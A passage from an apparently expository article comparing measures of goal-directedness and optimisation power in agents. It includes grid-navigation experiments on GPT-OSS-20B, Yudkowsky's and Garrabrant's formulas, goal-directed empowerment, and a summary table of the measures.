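Arghal and colleagues came closer to such a test when they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and changed the grids without changing their difficulty, for example by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which suggests that it was following the marked goal and not a habit of moving in a certain direction. But performance fell as grids got larger and had more walls, so failure on a difficult grid could reflect a lack of ability.

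Some grids also contained a key. When the key was necessary to open a door, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The mutual information between the goal and the final position wouldn't reveal these detours if the model still reached the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then recovered planned moves and a rough map of the agent's position and the goal from the model's internal activity. The model's actions were mostly consistent with this map. Combining such evidence with behaviour can help distinguish a model that is mistaken about where the goal is from one that isn't trying to reach it. Neither MEG nor goal information can make this distinction alone.

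### Optimisation measured in bits

Writers on AI alignment forums have tried to measure optimisation without referring to an agent's inputs or abilities. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and asking how unlikely it would be to do at least as well by chance:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / P(outcome at least as good as the one achieved)).

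*Towards Measures of Optimisation* calculates the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, using a *default distribution* that describes what would happen without the optimiser. If eight outcomes are equally likely under this distribution and the agent achieves the second best, the probability is 2/8, so the agent's optimisation power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

Suppose each room in the hub example is equally likely by default. If north is the preferred room and the others are equally bad, the robot that always goes north has an optimisation power of 2 bits. If the named room is the preferred one, the obedient robot has 2 bits and the clockwise robot has zero. But a robot that picks a door at random averages 0.5 bits, because it scores 2 bits when it reaches the preferred room and zero otherwise. A positive average therefore doesn't show that an agent did better than chance.

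Scott Garrabrant suggested a version that avoids this problem. It is the size, measured as a KL divergence, of the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well on average as the agent does. A random robot then scores zero. The robot that reaches the named room 70% of the time scores 0.64 bits, the same as its MEG for that goal.

Both versions depend on the default, meaning what would have happened without the agent, and this is often unclear. If a sloping floor would carry any robot into the north room 90% of the time, always reaching that room counts as only 0.15 bits of optimisation power by Yudkowsky's formula. Goal information doesn't require a default, because it compares the agent's behaviour under each command with its average behaviour across commands. A fixed goal therefore adds nothing to the score, because it is already part of that average.

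### Keeping options open while pursuing a goal

Empowerment normally ignores goals. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, changed the definition to measure how much influence an agent can keep while it pursues a given goal. They calculate open-loop empowerment as before, but allow only those distributions over action sequences that achieve a minimum average performance:

max I(A;S'|s), subject to E[Q(s,A)] ≥ q,

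where Q(s,A) is the expected total reward if the agent carries out action sequence A and then acts optimally, and q is the required level.

Suppose the robot in the hub must reach the north room at least 70% of the time. It has the most freedom, 1.36 bits, if it goes north exactly 70% of the time and to each other room 10% of the time. If it must always go north, it has zero bits. If it only has to go north 25% of the time, it keeps all 2 bits. The robot that goes north 70% of the time has a MEG of 0.64 bits for the goal of reaching the north room. This MEG and the robot's 1.36 bits of freedom add up to 2 bits, so in this case each bit of commitment to the goal reduces freedom by one bit.

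To calculate the maximum, Catenacci Volpi and Polani modified the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm so that each update also favours sequences with a high Q, to a degree set by a weight μ. In a 9 × 9 grid with a horizon of two steps, where each step reduces the reward by one unit, agents that ignored the goal averaged 1.93 bits of influence and lost an average of 1.78 units of reward. Both numbers fell toward zero as μ increased. At intermediate values of μ, the agent kept some influence because different routes to the goal were almost equally good.

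They also derived a policy from this trade-off. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. The agent stopped at the entrance with μ = 0.03, stopped one cell inside with μ = 0.04, and went through to the goal with μ = 0.17. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that such caution can be useful if the goal may change. The method requires a known goal and measures the freedom compatible with it, so it can't show whether an agent pursues that goal.

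### What each measure requires

| Measure | Needs as input | Ignores | Zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information | Goal prior, start state and outcomes under each command | Whether outcomes match their goals, and any goal the agent pursues regardless of commands | Outcomes have the same distribution under every command |
| MEG | Actions, a way to run other policies, and a utility function or target variables | Behaviour outside the tested situations | No utility function considered predicts the actions better than a random guess |
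| Xu and Rivera's ratio | A policy and a classifier trained on optimised and random policies | Which goal the agent pursues | The policy could only have come from random choice |
| Regret-based competence, 1 − δ | Success on each goal and the best achievable success | Whether success depends on the command | The agent never achieves some achievable goal |
| Everitt and colleagues' GD | Performance on a task, its parts and random play | Goals that aren't in the prompt | The agent does no better than random play |
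| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | A preference ranking and a default distribution | How the outcome came about | Every outcome possible by default is at least as good as the one achieved |
| Goal-directed empowerment | Transition probabilities, a reward function and a required performance | What the agent actually does | No permitted choice of actions makes a difference to the outcome |
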